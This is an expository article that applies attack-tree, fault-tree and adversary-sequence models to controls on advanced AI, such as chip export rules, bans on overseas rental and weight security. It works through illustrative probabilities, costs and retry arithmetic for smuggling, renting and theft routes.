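# Sequential barriers and alternative routes in attack-graph models of AI controls

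## Attack trees, fault trees and what AI controls try to prevent

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an adversary's goal into the smaller steps needed to reach it. A fault tree does the same for accidents, working back from an unwanted event, such as a fuel line that nobody can shut off, to the failures that could cause it. Both diagrams can also describe the controls that governments and companies now place on advanced artificial intelligence, such as export rules for chips, customer checks at data centres and locks on the files that hold a trained model. Some of these controls form a sequence, and an adversary has to get past all of them, while others guard alternative routes to the same goal, and one open route is enough.

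US rules forbid some Chinese companies to buy the most advanced chips from Nvidia, the American firm whose processors train many of the largest AI models. Such a company can try to smuggle the chips in. Tom's Hardware's *Two Californian Nvidia AI chip customers are really Chinese-owned* relays an estimate that smugglers brought around $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in 2025. The company can also try to rent chips in a data centre abroad and use them over the internet. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026) reports that a company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved against this with a rule that, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), requires licences for advanced chips sent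 to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies. Or the company can skip the training and obtain a model that somebody else has finished.

Suppose the US government adds one more check on chip sales, requiring sellers to find out who really owns each buyer. If smuggling was the company's only way to get an advanced model, the check may make this much harder. If renting would have worked just as well, the company may have to do little more than change its plan. The check's effect depends on its quality and on what else the company could do, and testing the check on its own won't show those alternatives.

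The usual legal instrument for controlling chip exports is the export licence. The International Trade Administration's *Export Controls* page defines it as a government document that authorises a specific export transaction, and adds that most US exports don't need one. A licence can also cover re-export and transfer, according to the National Law Review, so the rules can still apply to goods after they leave the United States.

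The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is the licensing agency for most commercial goods. It regulates "dual-use" items, which have both commercial and military uses. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the item's technical characteristics, where it is going, who will use it and what for, and a smuggler mostly has to lie about the last three.

### Steps, routes and two kinds of node

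The company in this case is the excluded actor, meaning the state, company or group that the people behind a control want to keep away from advanced AI. A step is one thing the excluded actor has to accomplish. A route is a set of steps that together are enough to reach the goal. A control is a measure that makes one step slower, more expensive or less likely to succeed, so it affects a route only if the route includes that step.

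A small tree for the company has six nodes:

- The company has an advanced model to use (OR)
  - It trains a model on smuggled chips (AND)
    - It buys chips through a front company
    - It gets them across the border
  - It trains a model on chips rented abroad
  - It gets a copy of a finished model

The excluded actor reaches an OR node if any one thing directly beneath it succeeds, and an AND node only if everything directly beneath it succeeds. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, an early guide for aircraft designers, gives a rule for choosing between them. An event that would by itself cause the event above it goes under an OR. Otherwise, the designer works out what is necessary and sufficient to cause the event above and joins those things with AND. Renting chips would be enough without any smuggling, so it sits under an OR. Chips that a front company has bought in California are no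 use to a laboratory in Shenzhen until somebody moves them, so the purchase and the border crossing sit under an AND.

This tree and the probabilities, costs and quantities in every later worked example about AI controls are invented for illustration and are not estimates. The tree also leaves out a lot, including the data and skilled people that training requires in addition to chips, and the hardware needed to run a finished model.

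Even so, we can count the toy tree's outcomes. Each of the four bottom steps either succeeds or fails, which makes sixteen possible outcomes. The company ends up without a model in only three of them, where renting and copying both fail and at least one of the two smuggling steps also fails. The count doesn't measure how likely any outcome is, and well-guarded steps could make those three outcomes the usual ones. It does show that the defender has to block all three routes at the top of the tree, but can block the smuggling route by stopping either of its steps.

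Fault-tree analysts call a combination of events a minimal cut set if it brings about the top event but would no longer do so with any one event removed (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002). For an adversary's goal, "minimal attack set" is a clearer term. The company's tree has three such sets: the purchase and the border crossing together, the rental alone, and the copying alone. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, the 2002 manual for NASA, identifies sets with only one member as frequent "weak links" and the natural place to spend money on prevention.

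That advice needs some care here, because the length of a route in the tree depends partly on how finely the analyst chose to divide it. Renting counts as a single step only because the tree stops there. If the analyst breaks it into finding a willing data centre, passing its customer check and paying without attracting notice, it becomes an AND node with three steps beneath it, though nothing in the world has changed. The handbook advises stopping at the level of detail where the best failure data are available, which makes sense for valves with test records. There may be no comparable record at any level for a data centre's customer checks.

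Omissions matter too, and their effect depends on where they fall in the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues point out that a fault tree covers only the faults its analyst judges realistic. If the analyst forgets to list something the excluded actor needs under an AND node, the defence looks weaker than it is. Forgetting a route under an OR node makes the defence look stronger than it is, and can make an open goal look closed.

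The choice of top event can also hide a route. If the analyst writes "the company owns advanced chips" at the top, the tree leaves out renting, because a company can rent chips without owning them. The handbook reports that analysts defined the top event wrongly in a surprising number of cases, often because they had not checked it with the decision-maker.

### Where the diagrams come from

Fault trees began at Bell Telephone Laboratories in the early 1960s, in work on the Minuteman nuclear missile. In slides on the method's history, Ericson (1999) credits H. Watson and A. Mearns with developing them for the US Air Force to evaluate the missile's launch control system. Ericson dates the beginning to 1961, while Boeing's guide gives 1962. Boeing then took the technique from missiles to aircraft.

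According to Stamatelatos and colleagues, an early calculation for the Apollo programme put the chance of getting astronauts to the Moon and back unacceptably low, and the result discouraged NASA from making such calculations until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

Attack trees, the version of fault trees for adversaries, came later. Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer, has a patent on them, filed in December 1996, and he brought the idea to a wide audience of programmers with a magazine article, *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999). His example is a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or arrange for a faulty installation and come back later. These four options sit under an OR node. An AND node further down covers overhearing the combination, which requires the thief to listen in on a conversation and also get the owner to say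 the numbers aloud.

The analyst then gives each bottom node a value and uses these to work out the values of the nodes above. The simplest values are "possible" and "impossible". An OR node is possible if any of its children is possible, and an AND node is possible only if all of them are. If the values are costs, an AND node's cost is the sum of its children's costs, and an OR node's cost is the lowest of them.

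Attack trees use arithmetic close to that of fault trees, but they model an attacker who, unlike a failing valve, can choose the route most likely to succeed. A thief who finds the lock too good will consider the hinges. Schneier therefore insists that a tree is useful only when combined with knowledge of the attacker's skill, money, access and willingness to take risks. The same tree can lead to different conclusions for a start-up and a government.

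Attack graphs came out of computer security at about the same time. In *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, Swiler and Phillips (1998) of Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, set out to trace how an intruder might move through a computer network. Each node in their graph is a state of the attack, which records the machines the intruder has reached, the privileges gained on them, and what the intruder has altered so far. Each edge, a line from one node to another, is a single action that changes the state, and it carries a probability of success or a cost. Any path to the goal is an attack, and a short path is one with a low total cost.

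They had considered fault trees but found them inadequate because a fault tree cannot represent repeated attempts, the order of events or loops. Intruders move in loops when they start on one machine, move to two others, then return to the first and set off again with higher privileges.

An attack tree records what the goal requires, with no order among the branches, while an attack graph records where the adversary is and where it can go next. For AI controls, the most important difference is how they represent shared steps, which lie on more than one route. Suppose the front company can either ship its chips to China or install them in a data centre in Malaysia and rent them back to its parent. In a tree, the purchase has to appear twice, once under smuggling and once under renting, and a careless analyst will treat the two entries as separate events. In a graph, it can appear once, with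 two paths leading out of it, which makes it easy to see that a check on the purchase affects both routes. The November 2026 rule works somewhat like this, since it reaches renting through the supply of chips to the landlord.

### How series and parallel change places

The engineering terms "series" and "parallel" cause confusion when applied to security instead of reliability. In reliability work, parts in series are fragile because the system stops if any one of them fails, while parts in parallel are safe because each can stand in for another. Many readers assume the same holds for controls on AI, where the reverse is true.

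For example, suppose a fuel supply has two valves side by side, so that fuel can pass through either. If one sticks shut, the other still feeds the motor, so the second valve is a useful spare when the goal is to keep fuel flowing. But if the goal is to stop the fuel, the second valve adds another way to fail, because fuel keeps flowing if either valve sticks open.

Stamatelatos and colleagues assign assumed failure rates to such a pair of valves. The system runs through two phases. In each phase, a valve fails to open once in 10,000 times and fails to close twice in 10,000. At least one valve must open in each phase, and both must be closed when the phase ends. The chance of system failure is about 8 in 10,000, almost entirely because of valves that fail to close. With the same rates, a system with a single valve would fail about 6 times in 10,000, so the second valve makes this system slightly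 less reliable.

The handbook has a fuller case that considers two different failures in the same plumbing, which has two parallel lines with two valves in series on each. In the first, the operator can't stop the fuel. If the first valve on line A sticks open, the only single further failure that would cause this is the second valve on line A sticking open too. In the second, the motor gets no fuel. If the first valve on line A sticks shut, this happens when either valve on line B also sticks shut.

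A defender trying to keep an excluded actor from advanced AI is like the operator trying to stop the fuel. Controls in series on one route back each other up, because all of them must fail before the actor gets through. Parallel routes are dangerous because the defence fails if any one of them is open.

| Arrangement | What the excluded actor needs | What the defender needs |
|---|---|---|
| Several controls on one route | To get past every control | One control that holds |
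| Several routes to the same goal | One route that works | Every route closed |

The last two columns are logical opposites, and replacing every event with its failure to happen and swapping AND with OR converts a tree from one to the other. For the company above, "rents, or copies, or both buys and ships" becomes "fails to rent, and fails to copy, and fails either to buy or to ship". Stamatelatos and colleagues call the converted diagram a success tree, where success means that the unwanted event does not occur. The terms "cut set" and "cut" are easy to confuse. A fault-tree analyst's "cut set" is a set of events that causes the disaster, while a graph theorist's "cut" is a set of links whose removal prevents passage. For AI controls, the graph theorist's cut is a blocking set, meaning a set of steps whose denial closes every route.

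Two slogans about defence follow from the two rows of the table. The first, that layers compound, is true of controls on a single route. Each further control makes the route harder to get through, and the chances of getting past each one multiply if the controls fail independently. The second, that a defence is only as strong as its weakest part, is true of separate routes, at least against an adversary who can find the easiest one. Schneier compares a defence that neglects the easier routes to an enormous stake driven into the ground in the hope that the enemy will run straight into it.

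Each slogan fails where the other applies. On a single route, the weakest part does not set the strength of the whole, because a weak lock behind a strong one does not weaken the strong one. A fifth check on smuggled chips does not add a layer of protection against a company that rents instead. In the company's six-node tree, the first slogan, about layers, holds inside the smuggling branch, and the second, about the weakest part, holds at the top.

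## Controls that must be passed one after another

The steps of the smuggling route sit under an AND node, so the company's chance of completing the route is the product of its chances at the separate steps. For three steps A, B and C, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

where "P(B given A)" means the chance that the company manages step B once it has managed step A.

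Suppose a front company has a 0.5 chance of passing the supplier's checks. A shipment that clears them has a 0.6 chance of getting through the transit country, and chips that reach the laboratory have a 0.8 chance of staying in service long enough to be useful. These probabilities are invented, but the last step is a real obstacle. Nvidia states in CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* that it provides no service or support for diverted systems.

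Out of 100 attempts, 50 get past the supplier, 30 of those get through the transit country, and 24 end with working chips. The chance of success is therefore 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24. Each control stops at most half of the attempts that reach it, but together they stop about three quarters of all attempts.

Now the government adds a fourth control, such as a warehouse inspection in the transit country, and the company gets past it half the time. The chance falls to 0.12. The inspection would halve the chance wherever on the route it took place, and however good the other controls were. But each further control of the same quality stops fewer attempts. The fourth stops 12 in 100, a fifth would stop 6 and a sixth would stop 3, while each may cost the government the same amount and cause honest customers the same trouble.

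Multiplying the pass rates also implies, oddly, that a ten-point cut helps most at the control that is already the strictest. Cutting the pass rate at the supplier from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the product from 0.24 to about 0.19, while cutting the pass rate for staying in service from 0.8 to 0.7 lowers it only to 0.21. The cut at the strictest control may also be the hardest to achieve, so a defender would have to compare costs before deciding which control to improve.

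### Checks that fail together

The word "given" in the rule means that the figure for customs should be the share of shipments already past the supplier that also get past customs. Multiplying by that figure is always correct. Usually, though, the analyst knows only how each control performs when tested separately. Multiplying those separate figures is correct if the steps are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not affect the chances at another.

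A US indictment describes how sequential controls can fail. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), the defendants put non-working replica servers in warehouses so that the manufacturer's compliance staff would believe the real ones were still in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the real servers had already gone to China. Before a Commerce Department check in December 2025, one defendant and a broker allegedly prepared replicas again, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* reports that, according to the indictment, surveillance cameras filmed them doing it.

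Suppose the company audit and the government inspection would each miss 30% of diversions. If their failures were independent, 9% of diversions would get past both. But if replicas that satisfy the auditors also satisfy the inspectors 90% of the time, 27% would get past both, so the inspection adds very little to the audit. A different kind of check, such as switching the servers on, might add much more, because a smuggler could not pass it with the same preparation.

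### Costs, times and the order of steps

Costs under an AND node add up, as in Schneier's trees. If the company spends $2 million to set up its front company, $10 million on the chips and their transport, and $3 million to keep them running, a successful attempt costs $15 million.

Times add up only if each step has to wait for the one before. If steps can run at the same time, the total is the time taken by the longest. Suppose the purchase takes three months, shipping takes two, and the laboratory needs six months to build a hall for the chips. One after another, these would take eleven months. But the laboratory can start building on the first day, so the whole job takes six months, and the chips arrive a month before the hall is ready. A customs rule that holds up the shipment by one month therefore doesn't delay the job, and a rule that holds it up by three months delays the job by two.

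An ordinary attack tree cannot record this difference. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds a third kind of node, SAND ("sequential AND"), which an attacker reaches only by completing the steps beneath it in a fixed order. The plain AND node remains for steps that can happen in any order.

In the paper's example, an attacker can gain full control of a file server by either of two routes. The first has three steps that must be done in order. The attacker uploads a list of trusted machines through a flaw in the file-transfer service (3 units of time), uses that trust to run commands remotely (5), and then exploits a memory error to gain full privileges (7). The second route requires exploiting both of two flaws in the login system, which take 8 and 9 units, but the attacker can work on them at the same time. The first route therefore takes 3 +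 5 + 7 = 15 units, while the second takes only as long as its slower step, so the attacker can gain full control after 9 units.

An analyst who applied a single rule to all AND nodes would wrongly conclude that the ordered attack is faster. If all step times are added, the ordered attack takes 15 units and the other takes 17. If only the longest step counts, they take 7 and 9. The analyst might then spend the defence budget on the wrong flaws.

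Order also affects what an attacker spends on failures. With the costs above, the company spends $2 million on every attempt, another $10 million on the half that get past the supplier, and $3 million more on the 30 in 100 that reach the laboratory, for an average of $7.9 million per attempt. Swapping the pass rates, so that the supplier's checks let through 0.8 of attempts and the chips stay in service only 0.5 of the time, leaves the chance of success at 0.24 but raises the average spend to about $11.4 million, because more attempts fail after the company has paid for chips.

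Other things being equal, then, a defender who wants to drain the company's budget should prefer late failures, while the company would like to learn early that an attempt is hopeless. An attacker who can choose the order can put cheap and doubtful steps first. Jürgenson and Willemson, whose work Jhawar and colleagues survey, developed an algorithm that searches for the order with the best expected outcome for the attacker. A smuggler has less freedom, because it must buy chips before shipping them. The arithmetic also leaves out a risk of late controls, which is that chips that fail after three months in service have already done three months of work.

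### Trying again

Suppose the company makes five attempts instead of one, through five unrelated front companies, and each attempt has a 0.24 chance of success. The controls stop each attempt with probability 0.76, so they stop all five with probability 0.76⁵, or about 0.25. The company therefore has about a 0.75 chance of succeeding at least once.

The fourth control halves the chance of success per attempt to 0.12, but it lowers the chance of at least one success in five attempts by less than half, from 0.75 to 0.47. The company can get back to 0.75 by making eleven attempts. Halving the chance per attempt roughly doubles the number of attempts the company needs, and whether this stops anyone depends on the resources each attempt requires.

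If m is the average number of attempts until the first success, then m = 1 + 0.76m, because the company always makes one attempt and, with probability 0.76, fails and has to start over, needing m more on average. This gives m = 1/0.24, or about 4.2. At an average of $7.9 million each, the company should expect to spend about $33 million before it succeeds once, more than twice the $15 million that a successful attempt costs.

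Retries greatly weaken the defence if the company needs only one working shipment. If it needs a steady flow of chips, the more useful figure is the share of shipments that gets through, which averages 24 per cent however many the company sends. The fourth control halves that flow.

The five attempts must also be independent of each other, and an attentive defender will try to prevent that. *Toward a Theory of Cyber Attacks* (Valizadeh and van Dijk, 2019) models a defender who learns from every move it observes as the attacker advances. The outcome depends on how fast the defender learns. If its chance of recognising and halting the next move levels off below 100%, the attacker can reach its goal in a time that grows only moderately with the number of steps. If the attacker's chance of slipping through falls quickly enough (with the inverse square of the number of observed moves, in the paper's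 analysis), a long attack almost never finishes within a realistic time.

Suppose customs learns enough from each failed shipment to halve the company's chance on the next, so that the chances run 0.24, 0.12, 0.06 and so on. The probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is then 0.40, compared with 0.75 if the chance stayed at 0.24. Unlimited attempts would raise it only to 0.41, because later attempts almost never succeed. The chances fall only if somebody notices the failures and passes on what they learned, so a supplier that turns away a suspicious buyer and tells nobody does not reduce the buyer's chance with the next supplier.

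### Starting again or carrying on

When an attempt fails, the company may lose all its progress, or it may only have to repeat the failed step. This can greatly change how many attempts it needs. If a route has four steps and each attempt at a step succeeds half the time, the company needs an average of 30 step attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, compared with 8 if it repeats only the failed step.

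If the company keeps its progress, it repeats each step until it succeeds and then moves on to the next. By the argument used for m above, a step that succeeds with probability 0.5 takes 1/0.5 = 2 attempts on average, so four such steps take an average of 8 attempts.

If every failure sends the company back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Call the average number of attempts for one success E1, for two in a row E2, and so on. To get four in a row, the company must first get three in a row, which takes E3 attempts, and then make one more. Half the time this last attempt fails and the whole job begins again. So

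E4 = E3 + 1 + 0.5 × E4

which gives E4 = 2 × (E3 + 1). The same reasoning applies to the shorter runs. Since E1 is 2, E2 is 2 × 3 = 6, E3 is 2 × 7 = 14, and E4 is 2 × 15 = 30.

Probability theorists call this the waiting time for a run of successes. *Factorial Moments of the Geometric Distribution of Order k* (Mane, 2023) gives the average number of attempts needed for k successes in a row as (1 − p^k) / (q × p^k), where p is the chance of success on each attempt and q is 1 − p. With p = 0.5 and k = 4, the formula also gives 30.

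| Steps, each passed half the time | Average attempts if progress is kept | Average attempts if every failure resets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |
| 5 | 10 | 62 |
| 10 | 20 | 2,046 |

A fifth control adds 2 attempts if the company keeps its progress and 32 if it doesn't. The middle column is closer to the truth for many real controls, though people who say that layers compound usually have the right-hand column in mind. The gap is smaller when the steps are easy. On the smuggling route, with pass rates of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the average is about 4.9 attempts with progress kept and 7.5 with resets.

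Seizing a shipment sets a company back a good deal, because it loses the chips and the money it paid for them and has to go back to a supplier. A cloud provider that revokes an account forces the customer to build a new identity and pass the customer checks again. Prosecution can remove the people, the front company and its bank accounts all at once. A refused order hardly sets the company back, because it still has its money, its paperwork and its shipping agent, and can place the same order with another supplier the next morning.

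Even the harsher controls reset only the people, goods or approvals they reach. Prosecution stops the people the police catch, but others may carry on. In the server case, the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced two arrests and listed the third defendant as a fugitive. Fortune (2026) reports that the indictment alleges one defendant kept working after receiving news of other smugglers' arrests. A seizure may take a smuggler's cargo but leave the supplier's approval intact, in which case the next attempt starts partway along the route.

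Most routes therefore fall somewhere between the two columns, and where they fall depends largely on the chance of getting caught. *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data* (2021) models a computer intruder who, in each period, moves to the next step, gets detected, or fails unnoticed and remains at the same step to try again. The chance of moving on is the chance of success multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, assuming the two are independent.

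We can apply this to the four-step route by assuming that detection ends the campaign. Without detection, the company keeps its progress and eventually gets through. With a 10 per cent chance of detection on each attempt, it moves on with probability 0.45, stays put with probability 0.45 and gets caught with probability 0.1. Its chance of passing a step before getting caught is 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82, and its chance of passing all four is about 0.45. If the chance of detection rises to 20 per cent, the chance of passing all four falls to about 0.20. The steps themselves are no harder with detection possible, but each failure means another attempt at which the company may be caught.

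A defender can also reset an intruder's progress without detecting the intruder. Valizadeh and van Dijk mention regularly renewing cryptographic keys, which returns an intruder to its initial state. A cloud provider could do something similar by making every customer prove its identity again each quarter.

This burdens honest customers, who have to do it too. Kreidl (2025), in *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems*, analyses the trade-off for computer systems that face attacks in several steps. He finds that responding to an attack while it is under way can be the wrong long-run policy, even with perfect detectors, because constant countermeasures may do more harm than the occasional security failure. He also weighs the reduction in risk from resetting a system before any known failure against the time it is unavailable. His result matters less where one failure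 is irreversible, such as the theft of a model, because the provider can't recall the stolen copy.

### Adversary sequence diagrams

People working in nuclear security have dealt with chains of this kind for decades. *Safeguards System Design Methodology* (Winblad and Cravens, 1977) describes work at Sandia on protecting nuclear material and vital equipment, and discusses a tool called the adversary sequence diagram. *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* (Rodriguez, 2007), part of a Sandia training course, explains how to draw one.

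The analyst divides the site into areas, one inside another, from the outside world to the target. A protection layer separates each area from the next, and the adversary has to cross every layer in turn. But each layer can have several crossing points, such as a gate, a fence, a door or a stretch of wall. The sample facility in the course has six layers, with 2, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 crossing points, which multiply to give 72 ways in. A thief also has to get out, and may take a different route, so there are 72 × 72 = 5,184 combinations for a theft.

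Sometimes two areas share a wall when another area should separate them. The diagram then needs a "jump", a line that skips the layers in between. For the chip smuggler, buying from a second-hand dealer who already had the chips in China would be a jump past both the supplier's checks and the transit country.

Each crossing point has a delay, which is the time it takes to get through, and a chance of detection. Along any one path the delays add, and the chances of going undetected multiply. The course works through a saboteur who wants to destroy a pump:

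| Step | Delay in seconds | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Penetrate the fence | 6 | 0.1 |
| Penetrate the outer door | 84 | 0.6 |
| Penetrate the wall | 120 | 0.7 |
| Penetrate the inner door | 84 | 0.9 |
| Destroy the pump | 20 | 1.0 |

Somebody is certain to detect the saboteur when the pump stops, if not before. But the guards need 120 seconds to arrive, so detection helps only if the saboteur still has at least that much work left. The course assumes that detection comes at the end of each step. The saboteur has 224 seconds of work left after the outer door but only 104 after the wall, so only the detectors at the fence and the outer door can alert the guards in time. The saboteur gets past both undetected with probability 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, so the guards interrupt the attack with probability 0.64.

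The course then cuts the guards' response time to 40 seconds, lengthens the time needed to destroy the pump by 30 seconds to 50, and raises the chance of detection at the outer door to 0.9. Together these upgrades raise the chance of interruption to 0.9973, but according to the course, the site probably doesn't need all of them. The extra 30 seconds at the pump would alone raise the chance of interruption from 0.64 to about 0.89. They leave 134 seconds of work after the wall, so detection there gives the guards enough time to respond.

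Timing also matters for controls on chips. An audit may be certain to discover missing servers, but if it takes place a year after they left, the laboratory may already have finished training its model. The guards' 120 seconds corresponds here to the time officials need to recover the chips or make them useless. An audit that leaves less time than this before training ends comes too late to stop the model, though it may still help to convict somebody.

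In the Sandia course, the analyst calculates the chance of interrupting an attack on each path and rates the whole facility by the lowest chance. A more recent study by Sandia National Laboratories (2022) used several software tools to test a hypothetical small reactor against sabotage by teams of four to eight outsiders.

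## Alternative routes to the same goal

Smuggling chips, renting them and copying a finished model sit under an OR node, so the company needs only one of them to work. Its overall chance of getting a model depends on how it uses these options, and an analyst has three rules to choose from:

- If the company picks one route, the node takes the value of the best route, meaning the likeliest to succeed or the cheapest.
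- If the company tries every route, its chance of success is one minus the product of the routes' chances of failure.
- If the company needs a quantity, such as a number of chips, the analyst adds up what the routes can supply and compares the sum with what the company needs.

The Sandia course uses the best-route rule to rate a facility. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) lists the cost of the cheapest attack and the probability of the most likely attack among the typical results of attack-tree analysis.

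### Picking one route or trying them all

Suppose, again only for illustration, that the chance of success is 0.24 for smuggling (as calculated from its three steps), 0.72 for renting, and 0.036 for stealing a model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware.

A company that picks the route most likely to succeed will rent, and its chance of success is 0.72. A company that tries all three routes fails only if all three fail. The probability of that is 0.76 × 0.28 × 0.964, or about 0.205, so the company's chance of success is about 0.795.

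| Situation | Company picks the likeliest route | Company tries all three |
|---|---|---|
| No new controls | 0.72 | 0.795 |
| Chance of smuggling halved | 0.72 | 0.762 |
| Chance of renting halved | 0.36 | 0.531 |
| Renting closed completely | 0.24 | 0.267 |

Halving the chance that smuggling succeeds has no effect on a company that only rents, and lowers the chance of success for a company that tries every route by about 3 percentage points. Halving the chance that renting succeeds lowers the chance of success by 36 points for the company that only rents and by 26 points for the one that tries every route.

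Reducing the chance of success by ten points helps most at the strictest control on a single route, but on the easiest route when the company can choose among several. If the company tries every route, reducing the chance that renting succeeds from 0.72 to 0.62 lowers its overall chance of success by about 7 points, while reducing the chance for smuggling from 0.24 to 0.14 lowers it by less than 3. A control on smuggling makes a difference only when renting and theft would both have failed, and renting usually works.

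Multiplying the chances of failure assumes that the routes are independent. If they aren't, the true chance of success could be higher or lower. If every company able to smuggle chips or steal weights could also have rented, trying all three routes would give a 0.72 chance of success, the same as renting alone. If no two routes could both succeed, the chance would be the sum of the three, 0.996. An analyst who doesn't know how the routes are related can say only that the chance lies between those two figures.

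The example also assumes that the list of routes is complete. A forgotten fourth route with a 0.5 chance of success would make no difference to a company that picks the route most likely to succeed, but it would raise the other company's chance from 0.795 to about 0.90.

Whether a company would try every route depends on what the attempts cost. In a 2006 model by Buldas and colleagues, the attacker picks exactly one option at each OR node, the one with the best expected outcome. That outcome is the gain multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost and the expected penalties. Jürgenson and Willemson criticise this model in *Computing Exact Outcomes of Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, arguing that an attacker may do better by attempting several options if the risks are low and the chances of success are high.

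In one example, an attacker has to accomplish C and either A or B. Each attempt has a 0.8 chance of success and an expected cost of 1,100, including penalties, and the prize is worth 10,000. Attempting only A and C succeeds with probability 0.64, for an expected profit of 6,400 − 2,200 = 4,200. Also attempting B raises the probability of success to 0.768 and the expected profit to 7,680 − 3,300 = 4,380, a gain of only 180.

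We can do the same sums for the company. Say that an attempt at renting costs $30 million, an attempt at smuggling costs the average of $7.9 million calculated earlier, and an attempt at theft costs $1 million, and leave out penalties. The best route then depends on how much the company thinks a model is worth:

| Value of the model to the company | Expected profit from renting | From smuggling | From theft |
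|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $42.0 million | $16.1 million | $2.6 million |
| $40 million | −$1.2 million | $1.7 million | $0.4 million |
| $20 million | −$15.6 million | −$3.1 million | −$0.3 million |

A company that can pick only one route should rent if it values the model at $100 million and smuggle if it values the model at $40 million, even though smuggling fails three times out of four. If it values the model at $20 million, it should not try any route. "The easiest route" can therefore differ between excluded actors who face the same controls.

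For the company that values the model at $100 million, attempting all three routes at once would cost $38.9 million and bring an expected profit of $40.6 million, slightly less than from renting alone. It could instead attempt them one at a time. In *Serial Model for Attack Tree Computations*, Jürgenson and Willemson analyse an attacker who tries the options in a fixed order and skips any that earlier results have made unnecessary. They prove that this attacker is as likely to succeed as one who tries everything at once, but has lower expected spending.

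If the company tries theft first, then smuggling, and rents only if both fail, it spends $30.6 million on average and its expected profit rises to $48.9 million. Trying the routes one at a time takes longer, which may rule it out for a company racing a competitor. An investigator who discovers an attempted theft shouldn't conclude that the company was unable to rent, since it may have started with theft because that was cheap to try.

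### When the adversary needs a quantity

So far, success on any one route has given the company everything it wanted. But training a large model takes a lot of computing power, and a single route may supply only part of it. Suppose the company needs 100 units, and smuggling can supply 40, renting 70 and chips made in China 30.

| Routes that the company uses | Units supplied | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
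| Any one route | 70 at most | No |
| Smuggling and domestic chips | 70 | No |
| Renting and domestic chips | 100 | Yes |
| Smuggling and renting | 110 | Yes |
| All three | 140 | Yes |

Every combination that suffices includes renting. If the government closes renting, the company has 70 units and is 30 short.

Reliability engineers call this arrangement a weighted-k-out-of-n system. Wu and Chen (1994), in *An Algorithm for Computing the Reliability of Weighted-k-out-of-n Systems*, describe it as a system of n parts, each with its own weight, which works only if the weights of the working parts add up to at least k. In their example the weights are 2, 6 and 4 and the threshold is 5, so the part with weight 6 is enough alone and the other two are enough together. In the company's case the weights are 40, 70 and 30 and the threshold is 100.

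The company needs renting and either smuggling or domestic production (or both). The defender can therefore stop it by closing renting alone, or by closing both smuggling and domestic production. The best-route rule is misleading here because it treats the three sources as alternatives. It implies that a company shut out of renting will smuggle instead, and that the defender has to close all three routes.

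Partial measures can also add up across routes. The company has 40 units to spare, so cuts totaling more than 40 will leave it short, whichever routes they affect. For example, taking 15 units from each route would leave it with 95, which is too few. An extra check on smuggled chips may therefore matter a good deal to a company that needs both smuggling and renting.

However, a fixed threshold is often too strict a description. A company with 70 units could train a smaller model, or train the same model for longer. If the work done depends only on the number of chips times how long they run, a job that would take 10 months on 100 units takes a little over 14 months on 70. Closing off the rental route would then delay the company by about four months.

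Adding up the routes can also overstate how much computing power the company can use for a single job. Chips smuggled into China and chips rented in Malaysia count towards the same total, but they are in different places. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that training the most powerful models requires chips with very fast connections between them. A company with 110 units split between two countries may be unable to do a job that needs 100 in one place, although it could do several smaller jobs.

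ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also uses addition to estimate China's computing power, combining legal purchases, smuggled chips, domestic production and remote access to chips abroad. The total is equivalent to about 2.8 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing power China's AI industry needs and reached nearly the same total, though its author considers that method less precise.

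Estimates of how much each source supplies differ considerably. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, or roughly a third of China's total, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, attributes 22% of China's AI computing resources to smuggled Nvidia chips and 24% to remote access, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. By these figures, closing remote access would remove about a quarter of the supply if nothing replaced it.

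### Weights can be copied and chips run out

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* explains that computing hardware has a finite throughput, so two users can't use the same capacity at the same time. Economists call such a good rival. By contrast, anyone who has downloaded data or algorithms can copy and share them at almost no cost. The paper gives the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

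A company that has stolen a set of model weights can make as many copies as it likes, so stealing the same weights again adds nothing. Only one attempt needs to succeed, so either the best-route rule or the try-everything rule applies, depending on how the company behaves. A second shipment of chips, by contrast, is worth about as much as the first, so the quantities should be added together.

The defender's chances of recovery also differ. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer, or remove an intruder once it detects one, and the chips are then free for somebody else. A developer can't cut off a thief who has already copied its weights.

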